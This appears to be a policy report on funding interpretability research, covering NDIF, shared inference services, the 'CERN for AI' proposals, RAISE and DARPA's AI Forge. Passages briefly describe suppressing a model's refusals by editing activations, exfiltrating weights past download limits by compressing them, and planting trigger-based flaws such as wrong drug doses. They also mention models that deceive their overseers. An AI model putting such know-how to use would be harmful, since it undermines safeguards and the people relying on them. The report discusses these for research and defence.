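The pilot also gives some reason to doubt that hardware keeps researchers on small models. Participants mostly used GPT-2, whose small version runs on a laptop, and the 8-billion-weight model. They used the largest model only occasionally, even though it was free and already loaded. Six weeks may have been too short for people to move beyond practice experiments, and results from small models are easier to compare with earlier work. Still, a funder shouldn't expect researchers to switch to the largest models as soon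 as somebody hosts them.

### Why not use an ordinary supercomputing center?

Governments already own large computers with thousands of GPUs. At most centers, a researcher submits a job to a scheduler, waits, and receives whole machines for a fixed time. This works well for simulating weather or training an autoencoder, but badly for patching, in which the researcher runs an experiment for two seconds, looks at the result and decides what to try next. Submitting each run on the 70-billion-weight model as a separate job would use about 95% of the computing time to load weights, while keeping the machines between runs would leave them idle as the researcher thinks.

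The Ansbach group ran into this problem when they tried their software on a supercomputer at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen. Moving it from Nvidia to AMD chips took only small changes, but the center's rules caused more trouble. Its time limits didn't allow a continuously running service, and its security policy prohibited Docker, the packaging system NDIF's software depends on, so the group had to rebuild parts of the installation.

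A center can change such rules, and NDIF runs on hardware at one. Canada's Vector Institute introduced a permanent service for open-weight models in early 2026, so its users no longer have to start a model as a scheduled job. The largest such effort is at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Its computing facility, ALCF, deployed an inference service in 2025 that now has users at eight other national laboratories. Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* describes a catalog of roughly 35 models, with about ten loaded at a time and a queue for the others. In one evaluation, researchers sent over 50,000 requests to 15 models and finished about 40% sooner than if they had set up each model by hand.

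Argonne's service solves the scheduling problem but doesn't give interpretability researchers the access they need. It uses the same request format as OpenAI's commercial service so that existing programs can connect to it. A program sends a prompt and receives text, sometimes with the probabilities of likely tokens, but the format has no standard request for reading or changing activations. Users therefore get roughly the same access as customers of a closed model, even though the models are open-weight and the government owns the machines.

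Adding internal access would probably not slow such a service much. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built software that exports internal signals while a model serves users, and measured an average slowdown of 6% under moderate load. Their test covered reading activations but not changing them. It is less clear which software the service should use. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes a rival to NNsight for large models, reports that its developers couldn't test a version of NNsight across several machines because it ran out of memory, though they didn't test NDIF's remote service. A laboratory that adopted one tool today might have to replace it in a few years.

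### Could closed models go on the platform?

Bau also wants platforms like NDIF to let researchers study closed models. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), he proposes that a company keep its weights on a protected server while outsiders send in experiments and receive only the results. He and three other researchers call this "open-inference" AI in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote for the US government's AI Action Plan. They ask for long-term funding for projects such as NDIF, a working group on standards at the US agency NIST, and dedicated computing from the NSF and the energy and defense departments.

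The argument is partly about national competition. In early 2025, researchers studied step-by-step reasoning in China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI had not opened its own reasoning models. OpenAI has since released open-weight models, and NDIF offers one of them, so this point is now somewhat weaker. The proposal would also benefit the people who wrote it. Bau runs NDIF, Tom McGrath is chief scientist of the interpretability start-up Goodfire, and Sarah Schwettmann's nonprofit, Transluce, audits models for AI companies and governments.

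The main protection against theft is a limit on downloads. Bau suggests setting it so low that copying the weights would use everybody's combined allowance for months or years. A trillion-weight model takes up 2 TB. For a theft to take a year, all users together could download no more than

2,000 GB / 365 days ≈ 5.5 GB per day

That is plenty for patching, where each result may be a single score, but very little for exporting activations. Llama 3 70B produces 16 KB of activations per token at each layer, so the whole research community could export one layer's activations for about 330,000 tokens a day. Training an autoencoder may need a billion tokens. Researchers would have to train their autoencoders inside the protected system, and somebody would have to supply the GPUs.

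The limit also gives less protection if a thief can read the weights from inside an experiment. The thief might compress them to 4 bits each before sending them out, which would cut the year to three months. The host would therefore have to block direct access to weights as well as watch the traffic. The limit would not protect smaller secrets, some of which could be sent out in a minute. For example, NNsight currently gives each user an outline of the model's layers and their dimensions, which companies try to hide. Hosting a closed model would require a version of NNsight that disguises the model's design.

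A download limit doesn't prevent misuse either. Someone who can change activations may be able to suppress a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the answer they want could be as short as a page of text. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. With an open-weight model, a determined user could do this without the platform. A company that offered this kind of access to a more capable closed model would create a new risk, so it would have reason to admit only vetted researchers and inspect their experiments.

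None of these problems rules the idea out. Garçon shows that an AI company can let its own staff study large models remotely, but how much it would cost to give outsiders the same access is unknown. Companies have had little reason to find out. When NDIF began, Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google had not opened their models for outside research. Two years later, NDIF's main catalog still consisted of open-weight models. Bau and colleagues ask for a standard, but none of their three recommendations would require a company to use it.

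Choosing a host is also difficult. If the company runs the service, it can see what outside researchers are testing, decide whose requests go first and withdraw a model in the middle of a study. If a neutral body such as an NSF center runs it, the company has to hand over its most valuable property. Bau favors a network with both kinds of host. A company might agree to a neutral host for an older model first, since a theft would do less damage, and this would test the host's security before the company handed over anything more valuable.

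### Who sets the queue, and who pays later?

Even on a platform with only open-weight models, somebody has to divide the capacity. eDIF used the simple method of taking requests in order of arrival, but this gives a person who sends a thousand requests far more capacity than one who sends ten. The Ansbach group plans quotas or reserved time slots. At CERN, committees decide which experiments get time on the machines, but a committee would be far too slow for a two-second patching run. Committee review makes more sense for the few projects that would occupy a large model for days.

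The choice of which models stay loaded also affects what researchers study, since they tend to work with what is available immediately. An 11-person board, mostly from universities, advises NDIF on strategy and the community's needs. The staff could also publish how often users request each model and how long they wait, which would let outsiders judge whether the choices are fair.

Running out of money is a more serious threat to the service. According to the federal award record on HigherGov, a website that tracks government spending, NDIF's agreement runs from May 2024 to April 2028. By August 2025 the NSF had committed $6.2 million of the announced $9 million. The full sum averages $2.25 million a year. The project gets its GPU time from the Illinois center, and its website lists three software engineers. If the engineers left, users could still install the free software, but most users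 came to NDIF because they had nowhere to run a large model.

Other sciences have also had trouble funding shared tools. Neurodata Without Borders, a system that neuroscientists use to share recordings of brain activity, faced the end of its main grant in March 2026, and The Transmitter warned that it might no longer be maintained. eDIF's server stayed on after the trial because the participating institutions agreed to support it, while its organizers looked for further funding.

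Researchers planning a three-year study on NDIF in December 2026 would already need it to run beyond its current grant. NAIRR, the national computing program that is becoming permanent, could take over the GPUs. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) names NDIF among the program's users. Even then, the NSF would still need to pay the engineers, because new models keep arriving with designs the software has to support.

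## Would a CERN-style facility suit interpretability?

NDIF's current grant ends in 2028. CERN, by contrast, has run since 1954 on money that its member states owe under a treaty. Scientists and politicians keep proposing a "CERN for AI" partly because of this stability, and partly because CERN's members share machines that few of them could have built alone. But most of the proposals don't copy how CERN works, and several are mainly plans to build powerful AI systems, with research into how those systems work as a smaller part.

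### How CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN, and by 2023 it had 23 members. Each member sends two delegates to the council, one for its government and one for its scientists. The council approves the budget, sets the scientific program and appoints the director-general, usually for five years. Every state has one vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but the delegates try to reach consensus.

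CERN's members pay according to their national income. In 2022 Germany contributed 20.3% of the total, the UK 14.2% and France 13.4%. Together they supplied nearly half the money and had three of the 23 votes. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, describes the members as unusually patient. Some pay from their foreign-policy budgets, which politicians are less likely to cut. Greece could stay in during its debt crisis because CERN allows flexible payments. CERN does not guarantee that it will spend a member's contribution in that member's country.

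Suppose physicists at ten universities want to measure how a rare particle decays. They write a proposal describing the measurement, the equipment, and the accelerator time they need. A committee of scientists reviews it, and CERN's Research Board decides whether to approve it. If it does, the universities help build the detector and send people to run it, while CERN's own staff operate the accelerator. The data go to about 170 computing centers in some 40 countries, so the physicists can do most of the analysis at their own universities.

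In 2021, 11,175 visiting scientists used CERN's facilities, while CERN itself had about 2,500 staff, mostly engineers and technicians. Of the visitors, 1,757 came from the United States, which isn't a member. CERN centralizes the accelerators but leaves most of the scientists, and much of the computing, at other institutions. An institute that hired hundreds of AI researchers and put them in one building would be more centralized than CERN.

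### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The proposal closest to CERN's system of visiting users is also one of the oldest. In 2020 CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, was lobbying for a hub that would host up to 800 researchers. Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020) reports that Holger Hoos, one of CLAIRE's founders, expected the hub to provide computers and support staff but employ no permanent academics. Leading researchers would receive large grants and in return spend part of their time there, while keeping their posts at home. This would also reassure governments that feared a central hub would undercut their own AI strategies. A rival network, ELLIS, preferred several linked laboratories, and its coordinator Daniela Diaconu doubted that one organization could deal with everything people now call AI.

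Both networks were thinking of AI research in general. In April 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers backed a CERN for AI, but they wanted a distributed institute that would help scientists in other fields use AI. The plans grew much larger after July 18, 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen, seeking a second term as Commission president, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does.

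The most detailed plan comes from the Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Its first report, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, compared the roughly 32,000 AI chips in the EU's shared supercomputers with the 1.8 million that Microsoft reportedly wanted by the end of 2024. To address this gap, it proposed spending €30–35 billion over three years on one central site for researchers and up to five for computers. The motive was largely economic. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, which the think tank published as the International Centre for Future Generations, raised the prospect of a multi-trillion-euro market share.

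In early 2025 the Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* set out a detailed plan. About €25 billion would go to data centers. The founding members would be the EU and close partners, including the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Their political representatives would sit on the board, advised by two panels of independent experts, because the think tank expects governments to interfere anyway and would rather they did it openly. Program directors would each get three months to develop and defend an idea, then run a program for five to seven years. Some would fund teams at universities and companies, as in a DARPA-style program, while others would lead in-house teams on sensitive work, organized as focused research organizations. The plan therefore takes little from CERN besides the pooled money and shared machines.

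Interpretability has a definite but small place in this plan. At least a quarter of the computing and staff spending would go to "foundational" research, and interpretability is one of three examples, alongside networks with mathematically guaranteed limits and more reliable reasoning. A quarter of the whole budget would be at least €7.5 billion, which is very large for this kind of research, but the plan reserves none of it for interpretability. The think tank wants the quota because it expects the money to go to quick applications otherwise. It is probably right, and that risk is a reason to worry about putting interpretability inside an institution that mainly builds models.

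In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, suggests that companies and countries gradually merge their most advanced AI work into one civilian project. They would first make chips and data centers secure, then work together on safety, and only then use their combined resources to build much more capable systems. Interpretability belongs to the safety stage. The project could let scientists from around the world examine its strongest models through special software, in person, or both, without publishing the weights. Brundage gives no budget and leaves open how the project would treat military uses.

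Others would centralize even more. The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed moving the training of all frontier models into one facility. According to Lawfare, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, suggested an "island", a highly secure joint laboratory for superintelligence research.

A facility that trained its own models could give interpretability researchers the training data and every checkpoint, which a hosting service can't. But a few open-weight models, such as OLMo, already come with these, and a public body could train a larger model of the same kind for far less than €25 billion. Budgets that large are for matching the AI companies, which a government that mainly wants to understand AI doesn't need to do.

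### What the European Commission paid for

The Commission chose something much smaller and more distributed. In November 2025 it launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a "virtual institute" with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research program (European Commission, *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, 2025). Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* describes RAISE as the Commission's way of keeping von der Leyen's promise, although it links existing sites and centers on a series of grant competitions. A further €600 million pays for access to planned AI "gigafactories", or very large data centers (Gülen, *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science*, 2025). Together, the two sums are about 2% of what the Center for Future Generations had asked for.

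Most of RAISE is about using AI in science. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) gives its aim as helping researchers develop AI tools that speed up discovery. Interpretability would fit better in the part called "Science for AI". CORDIS's *Apply AI* describes the 2026 grant competition for that part, which is for a consortium of leading AI research institutions with their own facilities and many research teams. An interpretability group could take part, but would have to compete with every other kind of AI research.

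Supporters of a real CERN for AI found the Commission's plan inadequate. CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE, argued in Science|Business that the Commission was playing with words. It attributes CERN's success partly to its treaty, its purely public funding and its independence from companies, individual governments and the Commission. The Center for Future Generations urged the Commission to add a central site with its own researchers and concentrated computing power, partly because security is easier to enforce in one place.

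For interpretability, the distributed version isn't obviously worse. Hoos argued that a hub would surround visitors with the best people in their field, which may well help them. But researchers can share hardware remotely, as NDIF's users do. RAISE's more serious weakness is that it depends on a temporary EU program, when long-term funding was one of the best reasons to copy CERN.

### Is interpretability enough like particle physics?

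A collider can't circulate a beam until its ring is complete, so countries have a strong reason to pay for one together, and a second one is hard to justify. When the US House of Representatives voted in 1992 to stop funding a giant American collider, CERN was working on a similar machine at about an eighth of the cost, according to Frazier.

Computers for AI come in much smaller units. Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, points out that a public institution could add chips and servers in stages and so grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects. Four machines with eight A100 GPUs each can hold a model with a trillion weights. At 2024 prices they would have cost less than $800,000, so several universities could each buy a set.

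Training a frontier model is more like building a collider, because one run needs a very large number of chips working together. The Center for Future Generations reports that the EU's AI Factories program allowed at most €400 million of computing at one site, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, while companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. At the same price per processor, 100,000 would cost €8 billion. The need to pool money is therefore a good reason to share a facility for building frontier models, but not for studying them. A facility that builds models would still be harder to sustain than CERN, because AI chips last about four years on average and its members would have to keep replacing its main instrument.

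CERN also has no commercial rival. Physicists who want to study the Higgs boson have to use its collider, whereas a public AI facility would compete with companies for chips and staff. EuroHPC, the EU body that runs its shared supercomputers, missed its recruitment target in 2023 and ended the year with 36 staff, which it blamed on the scarcity of specialists and its own small administration. A facility modeled on CERN would need to employ fewer AI researchers than the Center for Future Generations' version, since most researchers would be visitors, but it would still need engineers who can run very large models.

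Companies also control the models that safety researchers most want to study. Chatham House warns that a public institute would depend on these companies for information, and that its staff might leave if they felt they were falling behind. But a central institute might persuade several companies to give it access and then compare their models, which no single company can do. Chatham House adds that interpretability research may not need the latest models. If so, a facility could avoid depending on the companies by studying open-weight models, but it would lose much of its purpose, because anyone with the hardware can already study those.

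Openness was easy for CERN, whose founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. A facility with powerful AI models would have to keep at least the weights secret, and probably more. Under the Center for Future Generations' plan, teams doing sensitive work would have very little contact with outsiders. Brundage suggests dividing up knowledge of training methods so that one leaker couldn't reveal everything, but worries that outsiders couldn't trust a project that was too secretive. Either restriction would make it hard for the facility to receive thousands of visitors from many countries, as CERN does. Research on open-weight models could remain open, but it doesn't need such a facility.

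Finally, CERN's members have to agree on a machine long before anyone can use it. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building the Large Hadron Collider. They could plan that far ahead because physicists broadly agreed on what to look for, including the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in the 1960s. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether to study neurons or features, and a method can go out of favor before a committee finishes planning around it.

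This disagreement is less of a problem for shared hardware, because the same GPUs can test both ideas. It is a serious problem for anything expensive that a facility would make only once, such as a standard network for everyone to study.

The CERN comparison works best for a secure site where outsiders could study the internals of closed models. The site would have valuable equipment, a small technical staff and many visitors, and researchers would submit proposals because access would carry risks. Bau's plan for closed models on NDIF already includes a neutral host, and an organization founded by several governments might be trusted more in that role than a single university or national agency. Chatham House notes that CERN's legal status and direct funding make it less vulnerable to political pressure than a national laboratory. But the companies would still have to agree, and storing several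 companies' models in one place would make the site attractive to thieves. Leading companies have promised access to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts that voluntary promises will mean much without legal requirements.

### Could governments found another CERN?

Frazier thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work, because the conditions that produced CERN no longer exist. The founding countries were neighbors with similar values, and they acted soon after the Second World War, when governments were unusually willing to create joint institutions. They agreed on a narrow purpose with no obvious military or commercial use. Several members then closed their own physics laboratories and sent the money and people to CERN.

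Governments see AI as a source of military and economic power, so they have much less reason to share. Frazier mentions South Korea's aim of becoming one of the top three AI countries by 2027, France's spending on national "champions", and American efforts to keep advanced chips from China. Even friendly countries limit what they share with each other. US law, for example, prevents Japanese citizens from contributing to sensitive research that the US government sponsors.

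Frazier still favors international research, because national programs tend to serve national competitiveness. Frazier considers the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts review published research and summarize it for governments, a more realistic model. Such a panel would be cheaper and could help governments understand disputes like the one over neurons, but it would not give interpretability researchers models or computing power. Its funding might also be insecure, since the IPCC relies on voluntary contributions from about 25 countries and lost nearly half its annual operating budget when the United States withdrew $2 million in 2017.

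Supporters can reply that a new institution doesn't have to be founded the way CERN was. Instead of a treaty, the Center for Future Generations proposes a "joint undertaking", a legal form that lets the EU set up a body with outside partners. EuroHPC, which has this form, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. Brundage would also start with whoever is willing. One company might contribute 1% of its computing, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Contracts could be written to take effect only once enough others had signed, so that nobody would take the risk alone.

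This is a good answer to the charge that governments could never get started, but it is less convincing about how the institution would last. CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding, whereas the Center for Future Generations has identified money for only the first three years and says that long-term commitments would still have to follow. Its plan also relies partly on license fees and on funding from companies in exchange for some rights to inventions. Frazier believes that CERN avoided many quarrels because it had no revenue to divide. Companies in Brundage's plan would probably also need special permission under antitrust law to cooperate so closely.

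Frazier's objection matters less for a modest facility that only studies models. A few governments could pay for one without closing any national laboratories or giving up their ambitions in AI. They might also find it easier to agree on, because none would gain a commercial product that the others lacked.

### Would it distract from enforcement?

In 2026 some advocates of binding international limits on AI argued that a CERN-style facility is a distraction. They think governments might fund a new laboratory to catch up with the leading companies, but that it would remain two or three generations behind and do little for safety. They think merging the leading companies into one project while everybody else paused would do much more, but they see almost no chance of it. In their view, the world lacks political will and enforcement more than research. They want governments to agree first on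 "red lines" that no developer may cross, and then to create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programs.

Supporters of a CERN for AI have several answers. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that an inspectorate would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI, just as the IAEA was not enough in Iran. The Future of Life Institute would create both an inspectorate and a joint facility. Countries could import large numbers of AI chips only if they accepted inspections, and the inspectorate would supervise the release of the facility's models. Juijn and colleagues argue that Europe can't rely on regulation alone, because making advanced AI safe and reliable is an unsolved scientific problem.

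If a treaty banned models that deceive the people who oversee them, inspectors could count chips, check training records and test how a model behaves, but they couldn't look inside it to confirm that it had no tendency to deceive. Some red lines are easier to check, such as a limit on the computing used for training, and governments could enforce those without waiting for better science. Enforcing limits on what a model is disposed to do will require better interpretability methods, and developing them will require funding.

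Those methods don't have to come from a CERN-style facility. *AI Preparedness*, a later set of recommendations for Europe from the think tank Center for Future Generations, lists major investment in basic safety science as an immediate step and a CERN for AI as a long-term plan. Governments that followed this order could start funding interpretability through existing institutions while negotiating over a larger one.

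## How does a DARPA-style program direct the research?

The United States already funds interpretability research through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk research for the US military. DARPA ran a program on explaining AI systems from 2017 to 2021. In 2026 it launched AI Forge, which offers university teams money to work on problems the government has chosen. Interpretability is one of the program's main subjects.

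### How a program works

A DARPA program begins with a program manager, usually a scientist or engineer who joins the agency for three to five years. The manager picks a problem, persuades the agency's leaders to fund a program on it, writes the call for proposals and selects the teams. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so the teams work at universities, companies and nonprofits. Several teams usually try different approaches to the same problem. Each team agrees to milestones, and the manager can expand, redirect or end its project depending on progress.

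To find hidden flaws in language models, DARPA could pay one group to train ten models, each with a secret flaw, such as giving wrong drug doses whenever the user mentions a certain town. Four other teams would receive the weights but not the list of flaws. Two would study individual neurons, two would use sparse autoencoders, and each team would have a year to find at least five flaws. If the neuron teams found seven each and the autoencoder teams found two each, the program manager could drop the autoencoder teams or ask them to change their method, and give the remaining teams harder models.

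A contest like this would produce evidence on the dispute over neurons and features. But the teams would get better at whatever the contest measured, and planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training.

The power to stop projects saves money only if the early reviews are fairly accurate. Suppose ten teams would each cost $1 million a year for three years, and only one of them has an approach that will work. Funding all ten to the end costs $30 million. If the manager keeps four teams after the first year, the program costs

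10 × $1 million + 4 × $2 million = $18 million

However, the manager may have stopped the team that would have succeeded. If r is the chance that this team survives the review, the average cost per success is $18 million / r, which is less than $30 million only when r is above 60%. Picking four teams at random would give 40%, so the manager has to do much better than chance. That may be hard in a field where two successive explanations of the same small networks both turned out to be incomplete within about two years.

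### Evidence from similar agencies

Much of the research on this way of funding science concerns ARPA-E, an agency in the US Department of Energy that copies DARPA's model. In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) contrast the agency's approach with ordinary public grants, in which the funder's staff rarely intervene once a project has started. ARPA-E's staff can abandon, shrink or expand a project and change its timetable and budget.

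Program directors also choose projects differently from review panels. Suppose three experts score one proposal 4, 4 and 4 out of 5, and another 5, 5 and 1. A panel ranking by average score would choose the first. A director could fund the second after deciding that the low score reflects a dispute between rival schools of thought. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's internal selection records to compare its choices with those traditional peer review would have produced. The directors tended to fund proposals on which the experts disagreed more, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called creative. These choices did not significantly worsen the projects' short-term performance.

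An interpretability panel where some members believe in neurons and others in features might likewise give mediocre average scores to ambitious proposals from either side. But Goldstein and Kearney's result is about energy technology, and good short-term performance doesn't show that a project will eventually lead to a breakthrough.

In *Building a Culture of Risk Taking*, Gerbi (2023) gives an insider's case for hiring ARPA-E's staff on fixed terms. People who know they will leave don't compete for promotion, so they can criticize each other's plans frankly. Gerbi adds that the agency's director has to make sure program directors aren't competing for money either. But a manager who leaves after three years may never find out whether a project worked.

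Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* describes a dispute between researchers and ARPA-E over a Nature Energy study of how the agency's start-ups performed. Goldstein thought it was politically important to show that high-risk projects did no worse than safer ones. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study had left out start-ups that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored. In the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), reviewers credited the agency's leadership, powerful program directors and active management with creating conditions for success, but added that these three features were neither sufficient nor necessary for it.

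In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues recommend the DARPA model for research that serves a definite mission, uses a technology at the start of its "S-curve", and takes place in an inefficient innovation system. A technology on an S-curve improves slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off. An innovation system is inefficient if, for example, promising ideas seldom reach the people who could develop them.

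Interpretability has a mission, at least for funders who want to make AI safer, and its methods are still immature. It is less clear that the research system is inefficient. AI companies employ interpretability researchers and can apply a promising method to their own models within weeks, but outside researchers often can't test an idea on a closed model at all. A program would add much more by getting outsiders access to closed models than by paying universities to repeat what companies already do.

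### Explainable AI, 2017–2021

DARPA has tried to direct research on explaining AI before. It planned its Explainable AI program in 2015, when most of the systems people wanted to explain were image classifiers and simple autonomous machines. The program aimed to help users, such as intelligence analysts and drone operators, understand these systems well enough to know when to rely on them. Eleven teams built systems that could explain their decisions, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

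The teams had to test their explanations on people. In a typical experiment, some participants saw only a system's decisions and others also saw its explanations. The researchers then compared how well the two groups understood the system, how much they trusted it and how well they did a task with its help.

One team at the University of California, Los Angeles, taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety locks. Participants watched the robot work and saw different kinds of explanation. A live display of the robot's internal decisions increased their trust more than a written summary did. The parts of the system that produced the most convincing explanations weren't necessarily the ones that most helped the robot open bottles.

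In a 2021 retrospective, program managers David Gunning and Matt Turek and two colleagues reported that about 12,700 people had taken part in the user studies. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations that took a lot of effort to understand could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The managers concluded that no single method worked for everyone, because different users needed different explanations.

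People who ran or evaluated the program wrote the retrospective, and the teams worked on such different systems that it is hard to say whose method was best. Still, the user studies were an achievement, and current interpretability research could benefit from more of them. They fit the later demand by Orgad and colleagues that researchers judge a finding by the decisions it makes possible.

However, user studies can't show that an explanation is true, because a person may trust and enjoy an explanation that has little to do with what the network computed. Researchers need experiments on the internals, such as activation patching, to check whether an explanation is true. The program also ended a year before ChatGPT came out, so its teams had spent four years mostly on kinds of AI that soon stopped being the main concern.

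### From the Action Plan to the first call

AI Forge began with one sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. It called for a technology program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. AI control means keeping systems within the limits people set for them, and adversarial robustness means making them hard to attack. DARPA was to lead the program, together with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government center at the standards agency NIST that works with AI companies. (CAISI changed its name in 2026 and now uses the acronym CAISSI.)

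The agencies held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence organizations. On June 1 they published the resulting agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge*, which lists 15 research challenges, five in each subject. They promised to revise it every six months because the field changes quickly.

Matthew Marge, the program manager, explains the reasoning in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the agenda. AI companies have the largest models and the computers to run them, while universities do basic research and train future researchers. Marge argues that some risky projects need both. DARPA also says that companies neglect many national security problems because solving them brings no immediate profit.

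On the same day, DARPA asked US universities to describe their abilities and interests. Each had three weeks to send a single response, approved by a senior official such as the provost. The request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), asked whether the university had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of being chosen, and if not, what had held it up. DARPA told universities that were unwilling to share their inventions with other participants not to respond. It received nearly 130 responses and took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". They show wide interest, but a short response takes a university little effort and keeps open the chance of a grant.

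The first call for proposals followed that summer and had closed by August, according to *AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. The agencies took about a year to go from a sentence in a policy document to a completed call, which is fast for a government and far faster than anyone could set up an institution like CERN.

### What DARPA counts as interpretability

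The June agenda defines interpretability more broadly than most researchers who study network internals would. The last column below is a judgment based on DARPA's descriptions of the five challenges.

| Challenge | What teams should work out | Does it need internal access? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagnostics | Which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and how they will behave under stress | Yes |
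| Long-horizon failures | Which earlier event made a system fail after a long series of interactions | No; teams must do without it |
| Automated explanation | How software can explain models to different users and keep checking that the explanations are true | Depends on the method |
| Agents | Why an agent took a series of actions, including its goals, plans, tools and memory | Partly |
| Scientific discovery | How to judge an AI system's scientific results when it surpasses human experts | Mostly not |

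The challenge on causal diagnostics is closest to the research described so far. DARPA says that many current methods show only a correlation between a feature and a decision. It wants methods that show which mechanism caused a decision and predict what that mechanism will do in new conditions. Activation patching already provides causal evidence about single prompts, but it is hard to turn that evidence into predictions that an operator can rely on. DARPA also hopes that the same tools could extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data, much as researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero.

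The agenda also sensibly warns that software that explains every decision in fluent language could lead people to trust a system too much if the explanations were false. DARPA therefore asks for continuous checks alongside the explanations.

For agents, DARPA wants methods that explain a series of actions instead of a single word. If a monitor detects odd behavior in an agent, the tools should suggest causes that researchers can test, perhaps by tracing the behavior to a particular part of its training. This addresses the complaint that most successful explanations cover only narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

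The other two challenges, on long-horizon failures and scientific discovery, are worthwhile but could lead to projects that don't study a network's internals. A government report that counted all AI Forge "interpretability" awards together could therefore overstate how much the government had spent on studying internals.

DARPA has since changed the agenda. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle. The two in interpretability are to predict failures early enough to act and to establish what caused a failure and how to correct it. The question about scientific results has moved to a new fourth subject, AI assurance. Interpretability's share of the challenges has fallen from a third to less than a quarter, though its two challenges are broad enough to include much of what the old list covered.

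### Following one proposal

Suppose three professors at an American university want to find out why a language model sometimes ignores a warning in the middle of a long document. Their next steps depend on the rules for the first cycle, which GovSignals' *About AI Forge* explains in its answers to applicants.

The professors first have to compete with their own colleagues, because each university can submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. If a university submits several, the reviewers read only the first that meets the requirements. A university with four strong interpretability groups can therefore put forward at most one of them, and might choose a group in AI control or robustness instead. The other groups can still join proposals led by other universities, which don't count toward the limit.

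One professor becomes the lead investigator and must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. A second becomes a co-lead. The third, a foreign citizen on an H-1B visa, can't hold either position because both are reserved for US citizens and permanent residents. This professor may be the technical lead, but needs government approval before the pitch stage and can't present the project there. Even permanent residents have to file the forms for foreign participants.

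The team describes its idea in an abstract of no more than five pages and adds CVs, a staffing and cost estimate, and a letter of endorsement from the university. It sends these to Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the program, and Riverside Research passes them to the AI Forge Governing Council. The council invites some applicants to Pitch Day, where a lead or co-lead presents the project in person or online. Universities generally pay for their own travel.

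If the council chooses the project, Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with the university. The budget can't exceed $1.5 million, including salaries and the university's overhead. DARPA's request to universities had mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, so the first cap was at the lower end of that range. The team estimates how much computing it needs and gets it separately through the cloud, with no fixed limit per project.

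The professors then have 12 months, at the end of which they show the Governing Council what they have built. They should release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the work, including companies and foreign governments. An unsuccessful team can revise its idea and try again in a later cycle if the idea still fits the new agenda. DARPA expects to issue a call about every six months.

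In August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects and no published results. On November 25 its site showed the agenda for the second cycle but named no winners from the first. It also still listed October 23 as the upcoming release date for the next schedule. The agencies may have chosen teams without announcing them, but AI Forge has no public research results so far.

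### Does it offer the right access?

Access to AI companies' models is the best reason for a university group to join AI Forge. The agenda promises university researchers "frontier-scale compute and models". But the answers to applicants mention only computing and model credits, and credits for a company's ordinary service don't include access to a model's internals. Unless the companies also provide that access, the three professors will have to study an open-weight model on rented machines.

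That would still be useful, because a team could run the largest open-weight models without buying hardware or waiting for NDIF, and could store enough activations to train its own sparse autoencoders. This work wouldn't show whether the findings apply to closed models. But DARPA is in a better position than most funders to ask companies to check, because eight companies have already helped write the agenda and want to sell to the government.

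### One year at a time

Short projects suit some kinds of interpretability research well. A year is enough to test whether a method works on a larger model, build a set of models with planted flaws, or try to reproduce a famous result. The funder can also quickly stop paying for a bad idea.

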